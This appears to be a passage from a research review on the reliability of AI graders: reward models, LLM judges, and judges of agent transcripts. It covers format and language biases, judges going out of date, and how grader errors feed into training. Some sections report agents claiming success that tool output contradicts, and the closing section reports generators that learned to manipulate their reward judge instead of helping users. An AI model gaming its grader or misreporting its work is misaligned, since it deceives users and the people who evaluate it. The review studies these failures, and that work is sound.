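| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

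Rewording changed the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The PRMs were less consistent at detecting damaged logic. Qwen's scores fell sharply for many solutions with an unfounded assumption but barely changed for others, while Skywork's fell much less on average. For solutions paired with another question, the paper's text describes Skywork as detecting the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it, but the paper's averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

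Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. But Qwen's score dropped by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched the question, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Some of the apparent misses may also not be failures. ProcessBench includes solutions that already contain errors, so their scores might already be near zero and unable to fall much further. One of the paper's examples inserts the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, which doesn't necessarily make the later steps wrong.

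The evidence for inconsistent detection is stronger, and the inconsistency matters more once a generator learns from the scores. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small generator with a process reward model's score as its only reward. The generator received near-perfect reward but solved under 4% of the problems.

Together, the two papers suggest that these PRMs tolerate changes in wording better than changes to the sequence of steps. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers combined step scores differently. Still, a PRM that passes a paraphrasing test may fail on output from a generator that often restates its progress or works in an unusual order.

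### Answer formats and markdown

Dontsov and colleagues found features inside a PRM that respond to formatting, but didn't test whether those features change its scores. Tests on other graders show that formatting can change the verdict. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (*reWordBench*, 2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways and tested seven classifier reward models and three generative ones. They noticed that in every mathematics pair, the correct solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong solution put it under a heading. Swapping the formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

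Part of the original 95% must therefore have come from recognising the box. But 73% may understate the grader's mathematical ability, because after the swap, any preference for the box counts against the correct answer. Using the same format for both answers would give a fairer estimate.

Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points, had a large effect on several LLM judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose:

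| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The last column comes from pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. For every judge except Llama, formatting mattered more than length. Correcting a judge for length, as AlpacaEval does, could therefore leave a larger bias in place.

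Markdown may be easier to read, so some preference for it could be legitimate. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other judges 73% to 97%. With only 30 pairs, each person's share has a standard error of about nine points, so the evidence that a judge favors markdown more than people do is convincing at 97% but weak at 73%. These are short answers, and nobody has shown how much headings and lists sway a judge reading a 10,000-token report.

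### Code and mixed languages

Programs offer a cleaner test because changing a variable's name or a comment doesn't change what the code does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, made six kinds of superficial change to code in five programming languages. Every LLM judge they tested was vulnerable, and the changes raised some scores and lowered others. Having the judge write test cases before scoring didn't solve the problem; the tests have to be run to show whether the program works.

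The language of the answers can also change a judge's verdict. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four LLM judges 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese, and in a mixture of the two. Compared with the English version, 10.7% to 14.4% of preferences reversed. All four judges were most accurate in English, but they showed no general bias towards English text. When one answer was a translation of the other, they usually called a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese answer more often. Language may not account for every reversal, because a judge can also reverse itself when it reads the same pair twice.

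*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used Cohen's kappa to measure the agreement between judges' verdicts in English and in other languages. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. On a question-answering dataset, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 for Spanish and German, which were among the more consistent languages. If chance agreement was 50%, the verdicts matched 65% to 81% of the time.

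A classifier reward model may rank answers sensibly within each language but use a different range of scores for each. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model's median score on safety questions was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. With the pass mark set at each language's median, half the answers pass in both. But when the researchers put Hindi content inside English text, the software identified it as English and applied the lower English pass mark, and 75% passed. A developer who filters training data with a fixed pass mark would keep more of the mixed-language answers, whether or not they were better.

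### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models less sensitive to form by penalizing them during training for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, then on the altered ones.

| Subset | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
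| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty helped with changes the model had never trained on, including changes to code. But the smaller drops in accuracy exaggerate the benefit. On Chat Hard, the drop shrank by about eight points, and more than half of that came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate on both the original and changed versions. The penalty still seems worthwhile for training a generator, since generators aligned with the more robust reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against those aligned with the standard one.

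### Answers from newer generators

A new generator can differ from an older one in style, reasoning and typical mistakes all at once. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested how this affects a judge fine-tuned on an older generator's answers in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). The team, mostly at Salesforce, divided nine generators into an older, weaker group, which scored 17% to 26% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which scored 42% to 50%.

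They sampled 20 answers per question from each generator and paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model's style. The older and newer sets used the same questions. They then fine-tuned three models as judges on about 70,000 pairs from one set or the other, using explanations written by GPT-4o.

A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The study's main measures are differences between these accuracies. In the table, A(old judge, new answers) means the accuracy of a judge trained on older answers when it grades newer ones. The ranges are in percentage points and cover different judges and training methods.

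| Measure | Definition | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | A(old judge, new answers) − A(old judge, old answers) | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Refresh advantage | A(new judge, new answers) − A(old judge, new answers) | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Backward compatibility | A(new judge, old answers) − A(old judge, old answers) | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
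| Question generalization | accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on training questions with new answers | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, and every judge improved on newer answers after training on that kind of answer. Judges trained on newer answers had a smaller drop on older ones, usually small enough that they could replace the old judges.

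Outdated training doesn't explain all the negative future-proofing figures. Newer answers may be harder to judge, for instance because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible. The same models' accuracy before fine-tuning provides a check on this. The next table gives the mathematics results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes explanations with right verdicts more probable relative to those with wrong ones.

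| Judge | Answers graded | Before fine-tuning | Trained on older | Trained on newer | Trained on older, then newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | older | 30.8% | 39.4% | 39.6% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | newer | 27.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Ministral-8B | older | 33.8% | 56.4% | 57.2% | 55.3% |
| Ministral-8B | newer | 29.1% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-24B | older | 40.8% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 66.8% |
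| Mistral-24B | newer | 38.0% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 66.1% |

Before fine-tuning, all three models were already three to five points worse on newer answers than on older ones. Training on older answers narrowed Ministral's gap from 4.7 points to 1.6. The refresh advantage is better evidence of distribution shift than this gap because it compares two judges on the same test. With DPO, the advantage was 7.0 points for Llama, 4.3 for Ministral and 4.4 for Mistral.

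The study can't show which difference between the generators caused the loss, because the newer group includes much larger models and the researchers didn't match the answers for length or style. All the generators date from 2024 and early 2025 and are ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a judge moves from their answers to long reasoning traces.

Judges often lose more accuracy on unfamiliar questions than on unfamiliar generators. A Mistral judge trained with DPO was 8.0 to 9.4 points less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from its training set. A judge trained on a question has probably learned something about its answer, which helps it assess later attempts. A benchmark that reuses training questions would therefore overstate how well the judge will do on new ones.

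### What continued training restored

A developer can update an old judge instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues gave judges trained on older answers one more pass through the training data, with newer answers. They report that this largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch for Ministral and Mistral.

Their accuracy figures don't support this. On newer answers, continued training raised Llama's accuracy by 3.3 points and Mistral's by 0.7, and left Ministral's unchanged. All three stayed about four points below judges trained on newer answers from the start. The paper presents near-zero values as the remaining advantage of retraining, but those values match the small gains from continued training.

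The paper also reports better future-proofing after the update, because the accuracy gap between older and newer answers shrank. Mistral's gap fell from 3.2 points to 0.8, but mostly because its accuracy on older answers dropped by 1.7 points. The updated judges trained for one pass over the newer answers, while the retrained judges had three, so a longer update might restore more accuracy.

### When the task is unfamiliar

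A judge may also fail because it wasn't trained to give the kind of verdict its user asks for. Huang and colleagues tested three fine-tuned generative judges on sets of four long answers, asking them to pick the best answer in one test and to score each answer separately in another.

| Judge | Invalid when picking | Invalid when scoring | Accuracy when picking | Accuracy when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
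| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B | 23.3% | 46.7% | 51.6% | 37.1% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 71.2% | 57.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 73.9% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

Length can't explain the rise in invalid verdicts, because the judge reads one answer at a time when scoring but all four when picking. Selene could evidently handle the text, since it gave a usable verdict in 92% of cases when picking and was right more than twice as often as guessing. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to fine-tuning on pairs, which left the judges unable to follow instructions for other tasks. General models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different problem, as they returned usable marks but ties lowered their scores.

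Software that forces the judge to output a number would eliminate invalid verdicts, but the numbers might be no better than guesses. It is safer to keep giving pairs to a judge trained on pairs. To choose among four answers, the judge could compare them in two pairs and then compare the two winners. The best answer would have to win twice, so a judge that is right on 85% of pairs would select it about 72% of the time if its errors were independent. Huang and colleagues didn't test this method, and it can't replace scoring when a developer needs to know whether a single answer is good enough.

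## Agent transcripts, 2025–2026

Agents work by calling tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's order database, and their transcripts can be extremely long. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected raw logs from agents answering research questions. The logs averaged about 287,000 tokens, roughly 30 times the mean document length in LongJudgeBench, and the longest had 7.5 million.

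Agent transcripts are hard to judge partly because they are long and partly because the agent's account of its work may not match the tool output. For example, an agent may write "The meeting is now booked" right after the calendar has returned an error. The judge has to check such claims against tool output that may be many steps earlier.

Success also often depends on something outside the transcript. If a user asks for a corrected spreadsheet, the saved file must be correct, but the judge may see only the agent's clicks and closing message.

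### AgentRewardBench

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 web-agent runs on tasks from five existing benchmarks. Experts labelled the runs, and the researchers compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges with those labels. Their own judging prompt has the judge assess whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects, how efficient its actions were and whether it got stuck in a loop. The judge is given the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the final page, but not earlier pages.

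No judge reached a precision of 70%, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures according to the experts. A developer who trained the next agent on those runs would be training it on many failed attempts.

By contrast, the benchmarks' own checking programs made the agents look less capable than they were. They passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. A fixed rule can miss a success that takes an unexpected form, such as a correct answer in different words.

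The agents' claims misled some of the judges. If an agent writes that it has applied a filter and the last page doesn't show the filter, the judge can either accept the claim or reject a run that may have succeeded. A more capable model would have the same problem, because its prompt doesn't include the page that would show whether the filter was applied.

### Sensitivity in long runs

Ameur and colleagues quote an analysis of AgentRewardBench's public data that divided the runs into thirds by length. The table shows the share of successful runs that three of the judges accepted. AER is an earlier method for judging web agents.

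| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that it doesn't show length alone caused the drop. Chance is unlikely to explain it. The figures for the longest third are consistent with 8, 16 and 21 acceptances out of 44 successful runs. If the group was that small, each figure has a standard error of six to eight points, while the drops are 40 to 66 points.

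But long runs differ from short ones in other ways. The longest third also includes capped runs, presumably those that a step limit cut off. An agent that finishes its task but keeps clicking until it reaches the limit never reports success, and its last page may no longer show the result. A judge that sees only that page could reject the run for lack of evidence.

Judges may also use length as a clue to whether a run succeeded. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *AJ-Bench* that successful desktop runs typically have fewer steps than failed ones. A judge that treats long runs as probable failures will often be right, but it will reject many of the long runs that succeeded. Long runs may also involve different tasks from short ones. Lù and colleagues report weaker recall on WorkArena++, a benchmark of multi-step office workflows, and many long runs could come from such workflows.

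Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether the judges became stricter or lost the ability to tell success from failure. GPT-4o accepted 36% of the successful runs in the longest third. If it also accepted 36% of the failed runs, its verdicts carried no information about success. If it accepted only 5% of the failed runs, it was too strict, but a run it accepted was still far more likely to be a success than one it rejected.

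### Runs with known faults

Mohammadi (2026) removed much of this uncertainty in *trajectory-judge* by constructing runs with known faults. The agent works at a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check whether the customer is eligible. It must then refund the authorised amount, or pass the case on if the customer isn't eligible, and write a reply that the records support.

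A fixed script follows this procedure without mistakes. Mohammadi's software changed one step in a correct run and replayed the altered run, so every tool response still came from the simulation. The simulated refund tool pays out even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check, as a real payment system would. This produced 400 runs, 100 clean and 300 with one of six faults. Because the software inserted each fault, the labels are exact and required no human annotators.

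Four of the faults leave the agent's reply unchanged: looking up the order again instead of reading the policy, requesting the policy for a product that doesn't exist, refunding without the eligibility check, and refunding an unauthorised amount. In the other two, the agent either stops early and sends a holding message or adds an invented promise to its reply.

Mohammadi measured recall, which here is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, and a second quantity called paired discrimination:

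paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge scores 1 on paired discrimination if it flags every faulty run and none of the clean originals, and 0 if it flags 60% of each, because the faults then make no difference to its verdicts. The table shows recall and then paired discrimination for Qwen2.5-14B in two roles.

| Fault | Sees only the request and reply | Sees every step and must check each one |
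|---|---|---|
| Four faults that leave the reply unchanged | 34–76%; 0.00 | 100%; +1.00 |
| Stops early | 100%; +0.66 | 96%; +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50%; +0.16 | 18%; +0.18 |

The judge that was given only the request and reply could not have detected the first four faults, since its input was the same for a faulty run and its original. Mohammadi included this judge as a control with a known answer. Its recall of 34% to 76% was only the rate at which it flagged clean runs in the same scenarios, which varied from 0% to 76% by scenario. On a newer version of the software that runs the model, the same prompt gave a recall of 20% to 26%, and the judge still did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

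When the model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The two roles differ in input and instructions, so Mohammadi also tried a judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply. Its paired discrimination on the same four faults was 0.69. Access to the steps therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the instruction to check them raised the figure from 0.69 to 1.00.

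The instruction didn't help with invented promises. Of the four sentences containing them, the judge that checked each step flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. The judge had both the promises and the records needed to check them, so missing information can't explain these failures. It apparently focused on the procedure and let the reply pass.

Instructions also can't make up for a weak model. Llama-3.1-8B, with the same instruction to check each step, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. It had the highest recall in the study, but its paired discrimination was slightly below zero. Taking a majority vote over three verdicts from the 14B model didn't help either. Overall discrimination was 0.81 with the vote and 0.83 without it.

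A clean run has only six scripted steps, including the final reply, so none of these failures comes from length. Long transcripts could add others. The experiment also covers only one kind of task and two small models, and its mix of faults is unlike what a real agent would produce. In 75 of the runs, the agent refunded more than the authorised amount, but its reply stated the authorised amount. The judge that saw the steps could therefore notice this contradiction as well as the fault itself.

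There were no false alarms in the 100 clean runs, but with so few runs the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases contained a fault, only 55% of the flagged cases would be faulty.

### More evidence for the judge

Judges have done well on phone tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built MobileJudgeBench from 931 runs by four agents on 68 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, two to four per run, and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers tested six judging methods, each with five models.

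| Method | Main evidence the judge sees | Accuracy across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | actions and 48 screenshots from across the run | 84.9–90.9% |
| SPA-Bench | all screenshots, with marks showing the actions | 80.1–90.6% |
| AgentRewardBench | last screenshot, screen elements, summary of the steps | 82.8–89.3% |
| AndroidArena | mostly text listing actions and screen elements | 79.0–88.2% |
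| A3, final state | last screenshot and its screen elements | 76.4–83.8% |
| A3, essential states | screenshots, checked against subgoals the model wrote | 78.1–83.7% |

Accepting every run would give an accuracy of 52.8%. The simple baseline with Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 90.9%. Before discussion, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs, so the best judges matched the final labels about as often as one annotator matched another.

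These figures look much better than those from AgentRewardBench, but part of the difference may come from the share of runs that succeeded. A judge that accepts 85% of successes and rejects 85% of failures has a precision of 85% if half of the runs succeeded, but only 65% if a quarter did. MobileJudgeBench is almost evenly balanced between successes and failures, which favours high precision.

The two A3 methods were the least accurate, and one of them showed the judge only the last screen. With GPT-5-mini, that method scored 76.4%, while the baseline with 48 screenshots scored 90.8%. The prompts also differed, so the screenshots may not explain the whole gap. Still, a final screen often can't show whether an agent sent a message or changed a setting earlier in the run.

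Adding screenshots can make a judge less accurate if each one has to be smaller. The researchers kept the total amount of image input roughly constant and varied the number and size of the screenshots. GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 fairly sharp screenshots, 90.6% with 48 smaller ones and 86.6% with 192 tiny ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B followed the same pattern. When image input is limited, a judge must therefore skip some moments of a long run or see them in less detail.

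Including the agent's reasoning changed the judge's accuracy little on average. When the judge had three screenshots, adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen's at 83.8%. False claims can still mislead a judge in particular runs, as they did in AgentRewardBench. The researchers also found that on the hardest runs, one model rejected too many successes and another accepted too many failures, so changing the judge's model can shift an agent's reported success rate in either direction.

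Shi and colleagues built AJ-Bench, which lets judges inspect the environment. It has 155 tasks and 516 runs. In the database, file and desktop tasks, software replays the agent's actions to restore the final state. The judge can then query the database, open the files or look at the screen. In the search tasks, the judge can look up the claims in the answer.

Access to tools raised the judges' F1, which combines the precision and recall of their acceptances, by an average of 0.13, to 0.72. The improvement is substantial, but a judge that accepts everything would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures (recall of 1, precision of 0.5). Shi and colleagues aimed for a roughly equal split in the database and file tasks, so judges with tools still make many mistakes there. To limit costs, the team gave tools only to GPT-5-mini, with low reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2,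 so stronger models might gain more or less.

Shi and colleagues also designed AJ-Bench's desktop tasks to keep judges from using length as a clue, choosing successful runs with many steps and failed runs with few. A judge that rates runs lower just for being long would do badly on these tasks.

### Steps, subgoals and whole tasks

A verdict on a whole run doesn't show where the agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones. For example, an agent must download a file before it can edit it. Annotators recorded which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it, producing 67,264 labels. Each task took an annotator five to 20 hours.

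The judge had to make the same decisions about an entire run in a single request, which could include hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process these requests. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors because the request was too large, had too many images or exceeded the context window.

The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions tested, with an experienced reviewer who labelled the runs independently. The first four rows use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". A judgment counts only if the judge got the preceding one right, so a mistake about the subgoal removes that step from the later rows.

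| What the grader decides | Human reviewer | Sol, maximum reasoning | Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step is aimed at | 98.4% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6% | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1% | 74.7% | 69.5% |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6% | 94.3% | 67.8% |
| Final status of each subgoal | 95.6% | 94.1% | 83.8% |
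| Share of the task completed (100% minus average error) | 96.0% | 93.0% | 86.5% |

With maximum reasoning, the judge was nearly as good as the reviewer at recognising completed subgoals, even in long runs. It was far worse at recognising impossible ones. The annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, and the judge marked only 5.1%. Its macro-F1 was 61.9%, not much better than the roughly 46% a judge would score by never marking anything as infeasible.

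Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option may seem missing until the agent opens the right submenu, and a code change may add a feature but introduce a bug. Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, because the two people working separately agreed closely on the same questions. Missing information may also contribute, because the judge's prompt contains only the screens that the agent reached, and the judge can't open a submenu that the agent never tried.

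More reasoning helped greatly with completion but made the feasibility judgments worse. Without reasoning, Sol marked 9.7% of cases as infeasible, which was closer to the annotators' rate. Paying for more reasoning might therefore give developers a less accurate picture of whether an agent wastes time on impossible tasks.

The high agreement on subgoals also doesn't translate directly to whole tasks. OSWorld-Pro's main ranking counts a task as complete only if the judge finds every feasible subgoal complete. If the judge is right about each subgoal 94.1% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all nine subgoals in only 58% of tasks. Errors probably cluster because subgoals depend on one another, which would raise the figure.

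These results are still much better than AgentRewardBench's length analysis would suggest. The judge was a newer model, saw screenshots from the whole run and had a list of subgoals to look for. Any of these could account for the improvement, and Wang and colleagues didn't test them separately. Their results show that a judge can follow a desktop run with many steps if it has enough evidence and a specific question to answer.

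### Locating and explaining errors

To repair an agent, developers need to know which step failed and why. Deshpande and colleagues tested this on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces from research tasks and software repairs. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors, about six per trace, and assigned each a category, such as a badly formatted tool call, an invented tool result or a departure from the goal.

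Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its location accuracy was 54.6% on the research tasks and 23.8% on the software tasks. Its joint accuracy, which requires both the right location and the right category, was only 18.3% and 5.0%, respectively. The low joint accuracy comes partly from the classification scheme. A judge that finds the faulty step but labels the problem "goal deviation" instead of "task orchestration" gets no credit on this measure, though its answer might be enough for an engineer.

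Performance was worse on longer traces. Length had a rank correlation of −0.51 with location accuracy and −0.35 with joint accuracy. These correlations are again across different traces, and longer ones may come from harder tasks and contain more errors to find. The software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process them.

The judges read the raw logs, including the formatting that monitoring software adds, so trimmed traces might have been easier to fit in context and to read. Raising OpenAI's o3 from low to high reasoning effort on the research tasks increased its F1 for error categories slightly, from 26.4% to 29.6%. These results date from May 2025 and are weak evidence about models from 2026.

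In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had data scientists rate LLM judges' criticisms directly. Two agents worked on customer-support and data-analysis tasks, and open-weight judges assessed each step and explained any error they found. For every flagged step in 225 runs, the data scientists could call the criticism correct, accept its location but not its reasoning, or decide that the judge shouldn't have flagged the step.

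About 88% of the strongest judge's flags were in the right place, but only about 65% also had sound reasoning, so roughly one flag in four pointed to a real error but explained it badly. If a developer feeds such an explanation back to the agent, the agent might repair the wrong thing. Stronger models and more reasoning both improved agreement with the annotators.

These scores can't be compared with TRAIL's. Counsel's annotators reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged, so the 88% measures precision, not how many errors the judges missed. A judge that flagged one obvious error per run and ignored the rest could score close to 100%.

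Each judge assessed one step at a time, which was easier than searching a whole trace. But it saw only what had happened up to that step, while the annotators could read the rest of the run. An action that looks like a mistake at step 5 may prove useful at step 12, so some of the false flags come from the judge's limited view. A monitor that has to stop a harmful action before it happens faces the same limit, but a developer grading finished runs can avoid it.

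### Length, missing information and instructions

Length causes some failures directly, because a transcript with many steps can exceed a model's input limit. For this reason, three of TRAIL's eight judges could not grade the software traces, and only one family of models could grade OSWorld-Pro in a single request. Compressing the input avoids the limit but removes detail, as with the 192 tiny screenshots in MobileJudgeBench.

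Missing information causes judges to fail on transcripts of any length. A developer can test for this by giving the same judge more evidence about the same run. In Mohammadi's experiment, the steps of the run were enough to expose every fault in the procedure. In AJ-Bench, the useful evidence was often outside the transcript, so a longer context window or a more careful judge would not have supplied it.

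The corresponding test for instructions changes the question and keeps the evidence fixed. Mohammadi's comparison of the two prompts is the only clear example among these studies, and changing the prompt had a smaller effect than showing the judge the steps. With the instruction that exposed all the faults in the procedure, the judge still missed most of the invented promises. Also asking the judge whether the records supported each sentence of the reply might have caught more of them, but a model that can't do the checking, like the 8B judge, would need replacing.

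The fall in sensitivity on AgentRewardBench's longest runs doesn't yet have an explanation of this kind, and neither does the decline on TRAIL's longer traces. Isolating the effect of length would require lengthening a run without changing its result. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a test that does this by adding redundant, repeated steps to the end of a correct run. The judge then compares the padded version with the original in both orders. A judge with a bias towards long runs will often choose the padded one.

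KC gives no results for agent runs. On ordinary text padded with repeated sentences, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge chose the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). Each language had only ten original texts, so the difference between the languages could depend on a few of them.

This test would need changes for AgentRewardBench, because the judges there accepted or rejected single runs, and the suspected error is rejecting long successes, not preferring them. An experimenter could pad short successful runs and count how often a judge changes its verdict from success to failure. The extra steps should be harmless, such as opening a help page and going back, because repeating a purchase would turn a correct run into a faulty one. They should also come before the final page, so that the judge still sees the result. If judges still accepted the padded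 runs, the fall in sensitivity would probably come from something else long runs share, such as harder tasks or a last page that no longer shows what the agent achieved.

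## What grader errors do to training and to measured results

A grading error can matter a lot in training but little in evaluation, or the reverse. A constant error, such as one extra point for every answer, does no harm in training but inflates a published average. An error that affects one answer in a thousand barely changes an average, but during reinforcement learning the generator can come across such answers and learn to write more of them.

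### When a judge supplies the reward

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before its verdict is a safer source of reward. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment on over-optimisation, a larger model replaced human judges. This reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, marked about 164,000 answers in whole numbers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its marks. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave a mark without reasoning first. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate marks.

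Each judge supplied the reward for three generators: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. For every prompt, the generator wrote eight answers, and training made an answer more or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Here r is the answer's own reward. Subtracting the mean removes any error that is the same for every answer. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences, since an answer that scores 0.1 above seven equal ones gets the same advantage as one that scores 3 above them. On prompts where the eight answers are about equally good, a judge's slight preference for length could therefore decide what the generator learns. Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

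During training, the researchers scored each generator's answers to 1,000 new prompts with both the judge that supplied the reward and the reference judge. Nearly all the generators eventually got close to the top score from their own judge. When that judge was a non-reasoning model, the reference scores peaked and then fell. Larger non-reasoning judges gave a higher peak and a later fall, but neither larger judges nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the fall. With the 4-billion and 8-billion reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

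The judges' agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers did little to predict this. The table shows agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Did the generators' reference scores keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | no |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | no |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference judge's examples | 86.0 | no |
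| 8B, very short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | no |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | partly |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | yes |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | yes |

Three of these judges had nearly the same agreement with the reference judge, about 86, but led to three different results. The judge with the highest agreement of all was among those that failed.

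One reason is that the researchers measured agreement on 738 answers from the same collection as the training data, none of which came from a generator trained to score well with the judge. If a judge wildly overrates one answer in a thousand, a test of 738 answers has a 48% chance of containing none of these. A training run of 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 answers per step, would produce more than a thousand of them even if the generator never changed, and each would earn a large advantage. The generator would then write more answers like them, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers would matter less and less.

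### Rising scores without better answers

The reasoning judges had only appeared to succeed. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the generator had learned to manipulate its judge instead of doing what the user had asked. The reference judge gave these answers high marks, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn it about the pattern.

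The same generator, which started as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The generator scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another generator, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by manipulation. The generators that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

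Both kinds of judge therefore failed as rewards, but the reference judge's scores revealed the failure only for the non-reasoning judges. The reasoning judges may have learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that both overrated the same answers. Consistent with this, the reference judge gave low scores to generators trained with reasoning judges that had not learned from its examples. But GPT-4.1 was not used in training, so using a separate judge for the final test is not always enough protection. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, and a less closely related judge might have done better.

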